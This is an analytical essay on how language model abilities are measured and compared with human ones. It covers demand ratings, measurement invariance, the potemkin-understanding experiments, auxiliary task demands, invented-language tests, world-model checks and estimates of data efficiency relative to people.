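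To find a model's ability on one dimension, the team plots its success rate at each demand level, using only items on which no other demand is higher. They fit an S-shaped curve to these rates and take the ability to be the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, 3,785 items qualified and the ability was 4.3. The model's average accuracy on these items was 62%. Adding 500 copies of the hardest items would lower the average below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and therefore the ability, would stay the same. Repeating the procedure for all 18 dimensions gives the model's ability profile.

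Across the 15 models profiled, ability in the knowledge dimensions depended mainly on model size. Models trained to reason at length did better in logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, in modelling other minds. However, only about 300 items required modelling other minds at all.

Comparing the two profiles gives a simple forecast. A model with an ability of 2 on a dimension will probably fail an item that demands 4. For more accurate forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each model, using the item ratings and the model's past results. The table gives the chance that a predictor assigns a higher probability of success to an item the model solved than to one it failed.

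| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | Drastic drop |

A forecast based only on a model's average accuracy would score 0.5 in every row, because it would be the same for every item. The ratings therefore generalise to new material better than the alternatives, though their performance drops clearly on new benchmarks.

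These forecasts support the item ratings more than the ability profiles, because the predictor learns from the ratings and never uses the profiles. The profiles also depend on the team's choices. For instance, the curve fitting assumes that every model fails completely at level 20 and gives this assumption half of the total weight, which affects abilities near the top of the scale. An ability of 4.3 depends on the rubrics, GPT-4o's ratings and the selection of benchmarks, though not on other models' results.

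### Measurement invariance

Giving a dimension a human name such as "reasoning" doesn't make it the same ability in models and people. Comparing the two on one scale requires measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same ability have the same chance of solving each item. In item response theory, each item must have the same discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) for both groups. Suppose an item with a = 1 has a difficulty of 0 for people and 2 for models. At an ability of 1, a person has a 73% chance of solving it and a model has a 27% chance. A test full of such items would make models look less able than people even if their abilities were equal.

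Many things can violate invariance. A leaked item is easier for a model that has memorised it. Counting the letters in a word can be harder for a model than for a person, because the model receives text as tokens instead of letters. A model may also lose marks because of a strict output format that people can follow easily. On a very long test, fatigue may lower only the person's score. Giving the model a calculator changes the difficulty of only some items.

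Researchers who use factor analysis check invariance in stages. They test whether the same tests depend on the same factors in both groups, whether the loadings are equal, and whether equal factor values lead to equal average scores. They can interpret a difference in average scores as a difference in ability only if all three conditions hold. These checks require results from many people and many reasonably independent models on the same tests.

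The available evidence suggests that invariance often fails. If it held, items would have the same order of difficulty for people and models, apart from chance, but LeGris and colleagues found only a weak match on ARC puzzles. Ilić and Gignac's failure to fit categories of human ability is further evidence against invariance. Liu and colleagues' finding that difficulty is closely related to human working time is compatible with this, because their tasks range from single steps on a computer to long research projects. Over such a wide range, long tasks can be harder than short ones for both groups even if many tasks of similar length have a different order of difficulty.

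Even if people and models showed the same pattern of factors, they might not solve problems in the same way. Factors describe how test takers differ. A test of adding two-digit numbers would produce no factor among adults, even though almost all of them have the ability. A general factor among models may reflect differences in size and training data, which cannot explain a general factor among people. Kearns therefore argues for building categories from language models' own results rather than adopting whole theories of human ability.

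### Measuring breadth instead of intelligence

The opposing proposal is to drop "intelligence" as a construct and measure the breadth of a system's performance, meaning how many different kinds of task it can do to a stated standard. GDPval, for example, has tasks from 44 occupations, and a tester could report the number of occupations in which a model's work is acceptable. This requires neither an agreed definition of intelligence nor a general factor behind the results. Testers could also compare models with people without measurement invariance, as long as they make claims only about performance on those tasks.

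A model's breadth still depends on the accuracy required and on how tasks are grouped. Suppose model X scores 90% on five task families and 30% on five others, while model Y scores 60% on all ten. Both average 60%. If the standard is 80%, X can do five kinds of task and Y none. If it is 50%, X can still do five, but Y can do all ten. Dividing one family into several smaller ones could also change these counts.

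A count of tasks also gives no reason to expect success on tasks that weren't counted. Constructs exist to support such predictions, and the demand ratings show that a limited number of dimensions can predict performance on some new tasks. Breadth is the better measure for someone who wants to know what a system can do now and can test the tasks that matter. Predicting performance on untested tasks requires some account of what they have in common with the tested ones, but that account can rely on several narrow abilities instead of a general intelligence.

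## Whether passing a test shows understanding

"Understanding" has several meanings, and a test can be good evidence for one of them but irrelevant to another. Counting the tasks that a language model can do therefore does not settle whether it understands, although people often interpret its scores as teachers interpret pupils' exam results.

### Four meanings of understanding

The table separates four meanings, using fractions as the example.

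| Meaning | What it involves | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad correct use | Adding, comparing and ordering fractions correctly in many settings | Accuracy on varied tasks, including unfamiliar ones |
| A compact internal model | Deriving the answers from a few connected facts, such as where each fraction lies on a number line | Whether answers to different questions fit together, or a study of the network's internal workings |
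| Grasp of reasons | Knowing why two fractions need the same denominator before one can add them | Explanations, and correct answers about altered cases |
| Conscious comprehension | The experience of seeing how it works | None from answers alone |

Broad correct use is the easiest to test, because testers can measure it on a stated family of tasks. An internal model is harder to test, because two pupils can get the same marks in different ways. One may have learned forty procedures for forty types of question, while the other works everything out from the number line. Their marks will differ only on a forty-first type. The pupil with separate procedures may also give conflicting answers, such as calling 3/4 larger than 2/3 in one exercise but placing it below 2/3 in another.

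Answers to questions about altered cases show a grasp of reasons better than explanations do, because a pupil can recite an explanation learned by heart. Inferring conscious comprehension from answers would require a theory of which systems have experiences. Reports of experience are much weaker evidence in a model's case than in a person's, because the model's training text contains many such reports.

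*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists two opposite claims as a single misconception: that models think like humans, and that they have no understanding at all. Both confuse competence at tasks with human-like understanding. The paper suggests asking which concrete tasks a system performs reliably, and what kind of agency people implicitly attribute to it. This works well for disputes about broad correct use, but it leaves open whether a model has a compact internal model or grasps reasons, because those questions are about how it produces its answers.

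### Why examinations work for people

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a formal argument that success in an examination can show understanding in a person without showing it in a model. It has five steps:

1. An examination contains only a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a concept.
2. It still shows understanding in people, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways and examiners choose questions that expose them.
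3. The same examination shows understanding in models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways.
4. Models misunderstand concepts in other ways.
5. A model can therefore pass without understanding.

The main example is the haiku, a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. Someone who believes the pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few examples are enough to reveal the mistake.

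The formal version starts with the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of strings such that a person who labels every string in it correctly must have the correct interpretation. If a model labels the whole keystone correctly but gets some other string wrong, that string is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to give an illusion of substance.

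Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone holds one of three views about haiku: the correct one, the view that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or the view that any three lines with 17 syllables in total will do.

| Poem | Correct view | 5-8-5 view | 17-syllable view | A model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: 5-7-5, common words | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku | Haiku |
| Q: 6-5-6, common words | Not a haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
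| R: 5-7-5, rare words | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |

A person who judges both P and Q correctly must hold the correct view, so P and Q form a keystone. Neither poem is enough alone, because someone with one of the mistaken views could still judge it correctly. The model also judges P and Q correctly, but it miscounts the syllables in rare words, so R is a potemkin.

The third step of the argument sets a stronger condition than necessary. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a keystone for people also works for models if models and people can misunderstand a concept in exactly the same ways. But a keystone can work for models without this condition. A model that took the pattern to be 5-9-5 would make a mistake that no person in the example makes, yet it would reject poem P and fail the examination. A misunderstanding is a problem only if a model can have it and still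 pass the whole keystone. Low error consistency between models and people is therefore not enough to establish the conclusion, which requires finding models that pass the keystone and then fail elsewhere.

The framework also does not allow for slips. A single wrong label makes an interpretation incorrect, so a poet who once miscounted a syllable would count as not understanding haiku. In practice, experimenters have to decide how many slips are compatible with understanding, and the natural standard is the number that people make.

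The doubt is whether success on a test carries over to different tasks, such as writing a haiku after defining one. It doesn't affect the hold-out principle, which covers further questions from the same source.

### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, the team treated a correct definition as a keystone. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. The models then used the concepts in three tasks. In classification, they decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, they produced an example that also met other constraints. In editing, they changed or completed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

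In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when given a poem whose first line ended in "out", it completed the third line with "soft". In response to a separate prompt, it correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme. In another case, it correctly defined a haiku but failed to complete one that was missing most of its first line.

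The potemkin rate is the share of wrong uses among concepts that the model had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. Because guessing gives the right classification half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that rate so that 1 means chance level. The models therefore got about 27.5% of the classifications wrong, not 55%. (The conference version prints an overall classification rate of 0.44, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.)

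Averaging the models within each domain, and undoing the doubling, gives these shares of wrong answers:

| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory had the fewest errors in classification and by far the most in generation, while the biases had the reverse pattern. Differences between the tasks might explain this, but a general inability to apply definitions would not. The generation tasks in game theory added numerical conditions. For example, a model might have to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated number and an exact count of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no player can gain without another losing). Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed all of these tasks. A model that understands Pareto optimality could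 still fail such a task by losing track of the numbers.

One condition seems impossible to meet. The published prompt for symmetric games requires all payoffs to be different, counting both players together. But in a symmetric game, swapping the players' strategies swaps their payoffs, so every payoff occurs at least twice. This affects at most 7 of the 224 generation tasks.

The answer key is a more likely source of error for the biases. In the classification task, models had to say whether the writer of a post on the Reddit forum r/AmIOverreacting showed a given bias, such as overestimating how much other people notice them. The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. A short post often leaves room for disagreement, so some of the 35% may reflect disputed labels.

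### Models as judges of their own answers

A model might misuse a concept because it has a mistaken but stable idea of it, or because its idea changes from one prompt to the next. To separate the two, the researchers asked nine models for five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a new prompt, they showed each model its own example and asked whether it was an instance. The incoherence score is the share of judgements that contradicted what the model had been asked to produce, again doubled. It averaged 0.22, so 11% of the judgements were contradictory.

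The mismatch rate was 32% for GPT-4o but only about 2% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 still got about 24% of the classifications and 52% of the edits wrong, so inconsistent ideas of the concepts explain few of its errors, unless it tends to produce examples that are unusually easy to judge. Inconsistency is a better explanation for GPT-4o's errors. A low mismatch rate shows only that a model's judgments match its own examples. A model that generated 5-8-5 poems and classified them all as haiku would also have a low rate.

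The team's second measure needs no hand-made items. A model first answers a question from the benchmark MMLU. If its answer is correct, it writes five related questions, answers them, and writes a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model then marks the answers as correct or incorrect in separate prompts. Any mark that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. The average reported rate was 0.62, which is double the share of marks that differed (about 31%).

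Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. If the model marks its supposedly correct answer as wrong, they argue, then either the answer or the marking was wrong, and each would reveal a misunderstanding. If it accepts a wrong answer as correct, the misunderstanding goes uncounted. In their example about family relationships, a model had to name the relationship between two people when one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered third cousins, but then marked that answer as incorrect.

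The figure has several weaknesses as a lower bound on misunderstanding. Only the undoubled 31% is an actual proportion. One multiple-choice question is a poor keystone, because a model can guess the answer. A judge that understands the concept well can still overlook a deliberately subtle mistake. A judge that accepted every answer would be wrong about all the altered ones, which are half the total, and would have a rate of 1 regardless of what it understood. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a rate of 0.86 but an incoherence score of only about 0.1, may have been such a lenient judge. The published averages don't show how many of the errors were of this kind.

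### Do people apply what they can define?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not include a human control group in their experiments. To answer the worry that their tasks were too hard, they present selected mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. Selected examples can show that such mistakes occur, but not how many of the 27.5% are of this kind.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* disputes the second step of the argument. Students can memorise definitions and standard problems and pass examinations without deep understanding, and some people can give examples of a concept that they can't define. The post also criticises the doubling, but its corrected table also wrongly halves the generation and editing rates, which the team had never doubled. The post still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise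 badly, guessing that people's error rates would be below 20 to 30%.

Everyday experience supports the first of these criticisms. Many people can say that a Shakespearean sonnet has 14 lines in iambic pentameter, but far fewer could write one. Being able to define a concept therefore doesn't guarantee being able to use it in every way. A fair comparison would ask people and models to define the same 32 concepts, test each of them on the concepts they defined correctly, and use the same tasks and marking rules for both. It should also check whether people's errors on those tasks follow a few simple patterns, because the second step of the argument assumes that they do.

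The researchers accept that a keystone might need more than a definition. In a further analysis, they also required up to four correct classifications, and then counted a concept as understood if the model answered ten more questions about its use correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added, which they describe as a modest improvement. But answering all ten questions correctly is a strict requirement. If errors are independent, a model that is right 90% of the time would meet it only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Under the same assumption, a share of 0.40 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91% on each question, and 0.19 to about 85%.

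A weaker version of the argument survives these criticisms, because it doesn't need strict keystones. The same correct answer can be strong evidence that a pupil understands a concept but almost no evidence that a model does. Suppose half of a class understands a concept, 95% of those pupils can define it, and 20% of the others have memorised the definition. A correct definition then raises the chance that a pupil understands the concept from 50% to 83%. A model trained on thousands of textbooks might produce the definition 90% of the time even without being able to use the concept. With the other figures unchanged, a correct definition raises the chance that the model understands it to only 51%.

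The argument also covers too many models at once. It includes every misunderstanding that any possible language model could have, so one odd model would make an examination invalid for all of them. A buyer who wants to know about a particular model has to test that model. The experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates of later models have to be measured separately.

### Competence and performance

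The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed test that an ability is missing. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Hu and Frank place his article among attempts to design "species-fair" comparisons.

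An auxiliary task demand is a difficulty unrelated to the ability under test. Children often fail a task because they misunderstand the question or have to remember too much at once. Infants of six to nine months can look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say it, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Removing such a demand is different from setting easier problems. In arithmetic, larger numbers make the sum itself harder, whereas putting the sum into a story also tests reading.

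Hu and Frank compared high-demand and low-demand evaluation methods on 13 open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion weights and had not been fine-tuned.

| Ability | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing patterns of digits | Write the answer | Give the right option a higher probability than the others |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Give the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one |
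| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the probability of the word directly |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | Say which of two sentences is more correct | Give the grammatical sentence a higher probability |

In one item from the second row, a coat and a chair cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the task is to find the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. In the last row, a model might have to choose between "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs."

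Models generally did worse under the high-demand methods, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. The interaction between size and method was statistically significant for every ability except resisting tempting answers. In tests of digit patterns and word prediction on ten saved versions of OLMo 7B, the low-demand methods revealed both abilities earlier in training. A small model may therefore seem to lack an ability when its main difficulty is with the demands of the test.

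The four comparisons are not equally good evidence. Where the scores are accuracies, Hu and Frank measured the gap as a difference in log odds, ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is the accuracy. A model without the tested ability would choose the right one of two options 50% of the time, but might write the right answer only 1% of the time, which gives a gap of 4.6. A capable model that scores 95% by the first method and 90% by the second has a gap of only 0.75. So the gap could shrink as models grow even if the small ones had no hidden ability. This problem affects the first two rows. In the grammar test, guessing gives 50% under both methods, and the gap still shrank with size, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.046) and the gap stayed fairly flat in two model families. The word prediction result is clearer, although its low-demand method is almost identical to the pretraining task.

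The details of the test also affect which method is less demanding. Hu and Frank cite West and colleagues, who found that models were often better at writing correct answers than at choosing them, possibly because the wrong options were designed to be tempting.

Auxiliary demands may explain part of the potemkin rates. To complete a haiku, a model has to count syllables, even though it receives text as tokens. Prompts in the literary domain also combined three randomly chosen conditions, such as a theme, a required word and a ban on adjectives. A tester could measure the effect of these demands by asking for the syllable counts alone, or by setting the same conditions for a text that doesn't involve the concept. Models may similarly have failed at counterfactual analogies because they couldn't count along an unfamiliar alphabet.

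This defence must be testable, or it could excuse any failure. Someone who blames a demand of the task should name it before the test and predict that the model will succeed without it. If the model still fails, missing competence becomes the better explanation. The reason for the failure may not matter to a user whose work includes the demand. For example, a model that understands the haiku form but can't count syllables is of little use to an editor who needs haiku.

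### Following the rules of an invented language

Zimmerman and colleagues tested language models using invented languages and three groups of tasks. Their results are good evidence that models do more than reproduce superficial patterns.

In the story tasks, models wrote about 20 sentences in response to one of three prompts: a request for an ordinary English story, the same request with a list of rare letter pairs such as "qw", or a request for a story in a new language built from those pairs. In GPT-4o's stories, the median share of rare pairs was 0% with the ordinary prompt, 0.2% when the prompt only listed the pairs, and 57% when they formed a language. Listing the pairs was therefore not enough to make the model use them. But the stories had no checkable meaning, so a model could get a high score by stringing the listed pairs together.

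The verb tasks required a second, irrelevant verb beside each main verb, marked with the ending "-qw". When the prompt also asked for the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning, their measured similarity fell in every model. This is harder to explain by superficial patterns, because verbs that occur close together in ordinary English tend to be related.

The translation tasks provide the strongest evidence because they have answer keys. In one task, "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language but the future in the second, which marks the past with "-jx". A model that copied the endings would turn every past event into a future one. The task had about 15 such rules. All the models came closer to the answer key than random strings did, and Qwen3 sometimes matched it exactly when allowed to reason first. A harder version replaced letters with numbers and punctuation marks that did not occur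 in the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median of 0.65 and GPT-4o had 0.06, while OLMo and Llama scored 0.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results. The team searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. The weakest evidence came from Llama, the only model without further training after pretraining. In the story tasks, its use of rare pairs did not differ reliably between the prompt that listed them and the prompt that presented them as a language. The results are therefore better evidence about models with later training than about what pretraining alone produces.

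Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can form abstractions based on the meaning of instructions. The potemkin results, which also include GPT-4o, are compatible with this conclusion, since a model can follow a strange rule because of what the rule means and still apply a familiar concept unevenly.

### Tests for an internal model of the subject

Neither set of experiments shows directly whether a language model has a compact internal representation of the situation that a text describes, which researchers often call a world model. Good predictions alone are weak evidence for one. For example, suppose a program reads the record of a lift's moves between 20 floors ("up, up, down") and has to name a move that is possible next. If each move in a long journey is a random choice among the possible ones, a program that ignores the record and says "up" or "down" at random will be right about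 97% of the time, because the lift is rarely at the top or the bottom.

A program that keeps track of the floor should pass two further checks. First, it should make the same predictions about every later move after any records that lead to the same floor, such as "up, up, down" and "up". Second, its predictions should differ for at least some later moves when the records lead to different floors. For example, starting from the bottom floor, another move up is possible after 18 moves up but not after 19. The random program passes the first check and fails the second. A program that had memorised many individual records might tell most floors apart but make different predictions after two routes to the same floor.

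Mancoridis and colleagues list coherent world models among the areas where researchers have documented failures in language models, and cite *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) by Vafa and colleagues. As with other failures, a wrong continuation may mean that the model has no representation of the situation, or that it has one but doesn't use it properly. Zimmerman and colleagues note the same limit in their own tests, which examine only the output.

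Studying the network's internal activity can separate these cases. In the lift example, a researcher could train a small second network to read the current floor from the first network's activity. If this works, the information is present, but the first network might not use it. To find out, the researcher would have to change the part of the activity that encodes the floor and see whether the predicted moves change to suit the new floor.

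## Sample efficiency and the choices hidden in a claim about learning

Tests of a finished model measure what it can do, but not how much data it needed to learn to do it. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this obvious.

Sutskever illustrates the claim with two imaginary students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

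Doing well in contests after only 100 hours is a sign of sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. Doing well in an ordinary programming job afterwards depends on transfer. Sutskever's claim covers both, though a learner can have either without the other. Most attempts to quantify the claim concern sample efficiency.

### What a comparison has to specify

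The natural measure is a ratio, the amount of data a model needs to reach some level of performance divided by the amount a person needs to reach the same level. Calculating it requires six choices:

- Task family: for example, everyday conversation, or questions about law, medicine and programming.
- Target performance: the level of a five-year-old, an average adult or a specialist.
- Unit of data: words, hours, problems, attempts or bits.
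- Starting point: a newborn or an educated adult, and a network with random weights or a pretrained model.
- Learning that counts: pretraining, fine-tuning, in-context learning or all of them.
- Compute: a single pass through the data, or as much repetition and calculation as the learner can use.

Changing only the target accuracy can reverse which learner is more sample-efficient. Suppose a person needs 10 examples to get 60% of new items right and 100 to get 90% right, while a model needs 5 and 1,000. The model needs half as many examples as the person to reach 60%, but ten times as many to reach 90%.

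### Words and tokens

Patel's June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives the best-known figures. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million by adulthood, and that developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this "close to a million fold difference".

The estimate for people is reasonable. Someone who hears 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, will have heard 210 million words by age 18. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a similar upper bound of about a million heard words a month. Reading could raise the total to 400 million by age 20. Someone who grows up around little language and does not read might encounter only 30 million.

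The ratio of a million is less secure. If a person learns from 200 million words, it requires 200 trillion training tokens, which is in the upper part of Patel's range. Training on 10 trillion tokens gives a ratio of 50,000, and 100 trillion gives 500,000. An essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, which argues that most of the gap disappears on closer inspection, lists open models trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, giving ratios of 75,000 to 200,000. These ratios treat a word as one token, which makes little difference because a word is usually only slightly more than one.

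The next table varies what is counted for humans and keeps the model's training text at 40 trillion tokens in every row except the last.

| What counts | Person | Model | Model ÷ person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by age 5, with little language at home (Frank) | 6 million | 40 trillion | 6.7 million |
| Words by adulthood (Patel) | 200 million | 40 trillion | 200,000 |
| Words by age 20, for a keen reader (Frank) | 400 million | 40 trillion | 100,000 |
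| Language and senses by adulthood, in tokens (a value within Patel's range) | 100 billion | 40 trillion | 400 |
| Signals from the eyes by age 12, against text, in bits (LessWrong) | 2,400 trillion | 160 trillion | 0.07 |
| Learning one new software tool from its manual, if both can then use it equally well | 1 manual | 1 manual | 1 |

The ratio differs by a factor of about 100 million between the highest and lowest rows. All the rows are valid, but they measure different things. The last row starts from an educated adult and a pretrained model, and counts only in-context learning. The LessWrong essay reports that leading models can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once.

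Every row of the table except the last also compares how much data each learner received, which can differ from how much it needed. A model that has read 40 trillion tokens can answer questions about law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages, which no person learns to do from 200 million words. Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply. To calculate a ratio of data needed, researchers would have to find the smallest training set with which a model matches the 15-year-old on a stated set of tasks.

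Frank adds that part of the apparent gap may come from how children and models are tested. Researchers usually give children simple tasks with a lot of help, and give models complex reasoning problems. He expects a large gap to remain after fairer testing, because adults pass most of the tests given to models with far less language experience.

### Evolution and the size of the genome

One reply to these comparisons is that a newborn doesn't start from nothing. Evolution may have supplied a prior, meaning the knowledge and assumptions a learner has before seeing the data being counted. A prior can greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Finding one rule among a million equally likely ones takes about 20 yes-or-no answers, but only three if the learner already knows the rule is one of a particular eight.

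Patel objects that the human genome is too small to contain anything like a pretrained model. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 to 2% codes for proteins, whereas the weights of leading models take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, because it has about 3 billion base pairs with four possible values each, which is 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells). If the whole genome described only these synapses, it would hold only 0.00006 bits per synapse.

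This rules out the idea that evolution stored the strength of each connection, but a short prior can still save a lot of data. For example, a network that looks for a pattern of 5 × 5 points anywhere in a million-point image needs 25 million weights if it has to learn the pattern separately at each position. It needs only 25 if its designer specifies, in one sentence, that the same detector applies everywhere. Patel accepts something similar, suggesting that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which determine what the brain learns to do better.

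In his interview with Patel, Sutskever grants that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so quickly. He doubts that it explains mathematics and programming, which are too recent for people to have evolved a specific talent for them. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, he argues, they probably have a better general method of learning.

The argument makes it implausible that people have a prior for programming itself, but older priors could still help. Infants seem to have some understanding of small numbers, space and objects, which is useful in mathematics. A student of programming also starts with language and years of schooling. People's ability to learn recently invented skills is therefore some evidence that they have a better learning method than models, but a proper test would have to remove the older knowledge or give it to the model too.

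### A game without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, changed a small game so that players could use less of their prior knowledge. In the original, a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people, given no instructions, finished it in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 key presses. Another 40 played a version with the same structure but unfamiliar textures, and needed two minutes and 6,500 key presses. A reinforcement learning agent with a reward for curiosity needed about 4 million actions for each version. Changing the textures therefore cut the ratio of the agent's actions to people's key presses from about 1,300 to 600.

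The team then built a larger game, in which the player has to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies, and tested 120 new people on each version.

| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
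| Background textures hide platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Textures hide platforms and ladders, and no two look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues about objects are missing | 20 minutes | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for helped players, but they relied even more on the general assumptions that distinct objects are worth exploring and that things that look alike behave alike. In the hardest version, players moved almost randomly, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. Many others gave up, so the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

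To check whether the changed pictures were simply harder to process, Dubey and colleagues gave the agent similar versions of the small game. They used the small game because the agent could not solve the large one. Hiding the meaning of objects, their locations or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent. When similar things no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many actions. The researchers attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across the whole image and so builds in an assumption about visual similarity.

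Removing all the cues made people about 11 times slower. If the same factor applied to key presses in the small game, people would need about 33,000, and the agent's 4 million would still be 120 times as many. The cues would therefore account for roughly one of the three orders of magnitude between people and the agent. People kept other advantages in the hardest version, such as knowing that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. However, the agent used a 2018 algorithm, and later ones need far fewer actions on many games.

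The same priors can be a disadvantage in a different kind of task. In another of the team's games, 30 people went straight to a visible princess, which ended the game, and missed the rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Sensory data

A child also sees, hears and touches things, and none of this is in the word count. The LessWrong essay estimates how much information comes from the eyes. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres carrying roughly 10 bits a second, a rate based on measurements of guinea-pig retinas. With a small allowance for the second eye, which sees almost the same scene, this comes to 12 million bits a second. In the 200 million seconds a child is awake by the age of 12, the child would receive 2,400 trillion bits. That is about 15 times as many as in 40 trillion tokens of text, which contain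 about 160 trillion bits at 4 bits each.

Much of the visual signal is repetitive, because a room looks almost the same from one minute to the next. The essay does not correct for this repetition over longer periods. In a comment on the essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says a fair count should also include the images used to train leading models.

Patel and Byrnes both reply by pointing to people who lack one or more senses. They argue that blind people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and Byrnes says nearly the same of people born both deaf and blind. He estimates that sight supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, though he had not checked the figure. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no count. Neither cites a study for these claims.

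If they are right, the number of visual bits can't be what makes human learning efficient, and the row with a ratio of 0.07 is misleading as an explanation. But deafblind people still touch objects, move around and learn from other people's responses. A small amount of such experience might teach things that are hard to learn from text. The case is therefore good evidence that the volume of sensory data is unimportant, but it doesn't show the same for direct experience.

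Frank suggests that the data also differ in quality. Adults often simplify what they say to children, and children take part in the conversation. They can ask about a word they don't understand, whereas a model in pretraining receives whatever text comes next.

### Learning to drive

Driving is a popular example because people learn it with so little practice. Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion miles using its supervised driving software. At an assumed average of 25 miles an hour, that is 8 million hours for Waymo and 400 million for Tesla, or 400,000 and 20 million times the teenager's 20 hours.

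The teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move, how to judge distance and what pedestrians tend to do. If all 93,000 or so waking hours count, the ratios fall to about 86 for Waymo and 4,300 for Tesla. Patel says the gap is at least three to four orders of magnitude even with this experience included. Tesla's ratio is within that range, but Waymo's is well below it unless its billions of simulated miles also count.

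The number of miles driven is a poor measure of how many the software needs, though, because both fleets carry passengers and would cover many of these miles even if the software learned nothing from them. The LessWrong essay also points out that the network has to fit in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. Larger networks generally need less data, and the brain is more than a thousand times larger than this if one weight corresponds to one synapse, which is very uncertain.

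Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of lessons with Waymo's data is unfair, but proposes a comparison he considers fair, in which a known general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours in real cars. He is confident that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because otherwise somebody would already have built self-driving cars this way.

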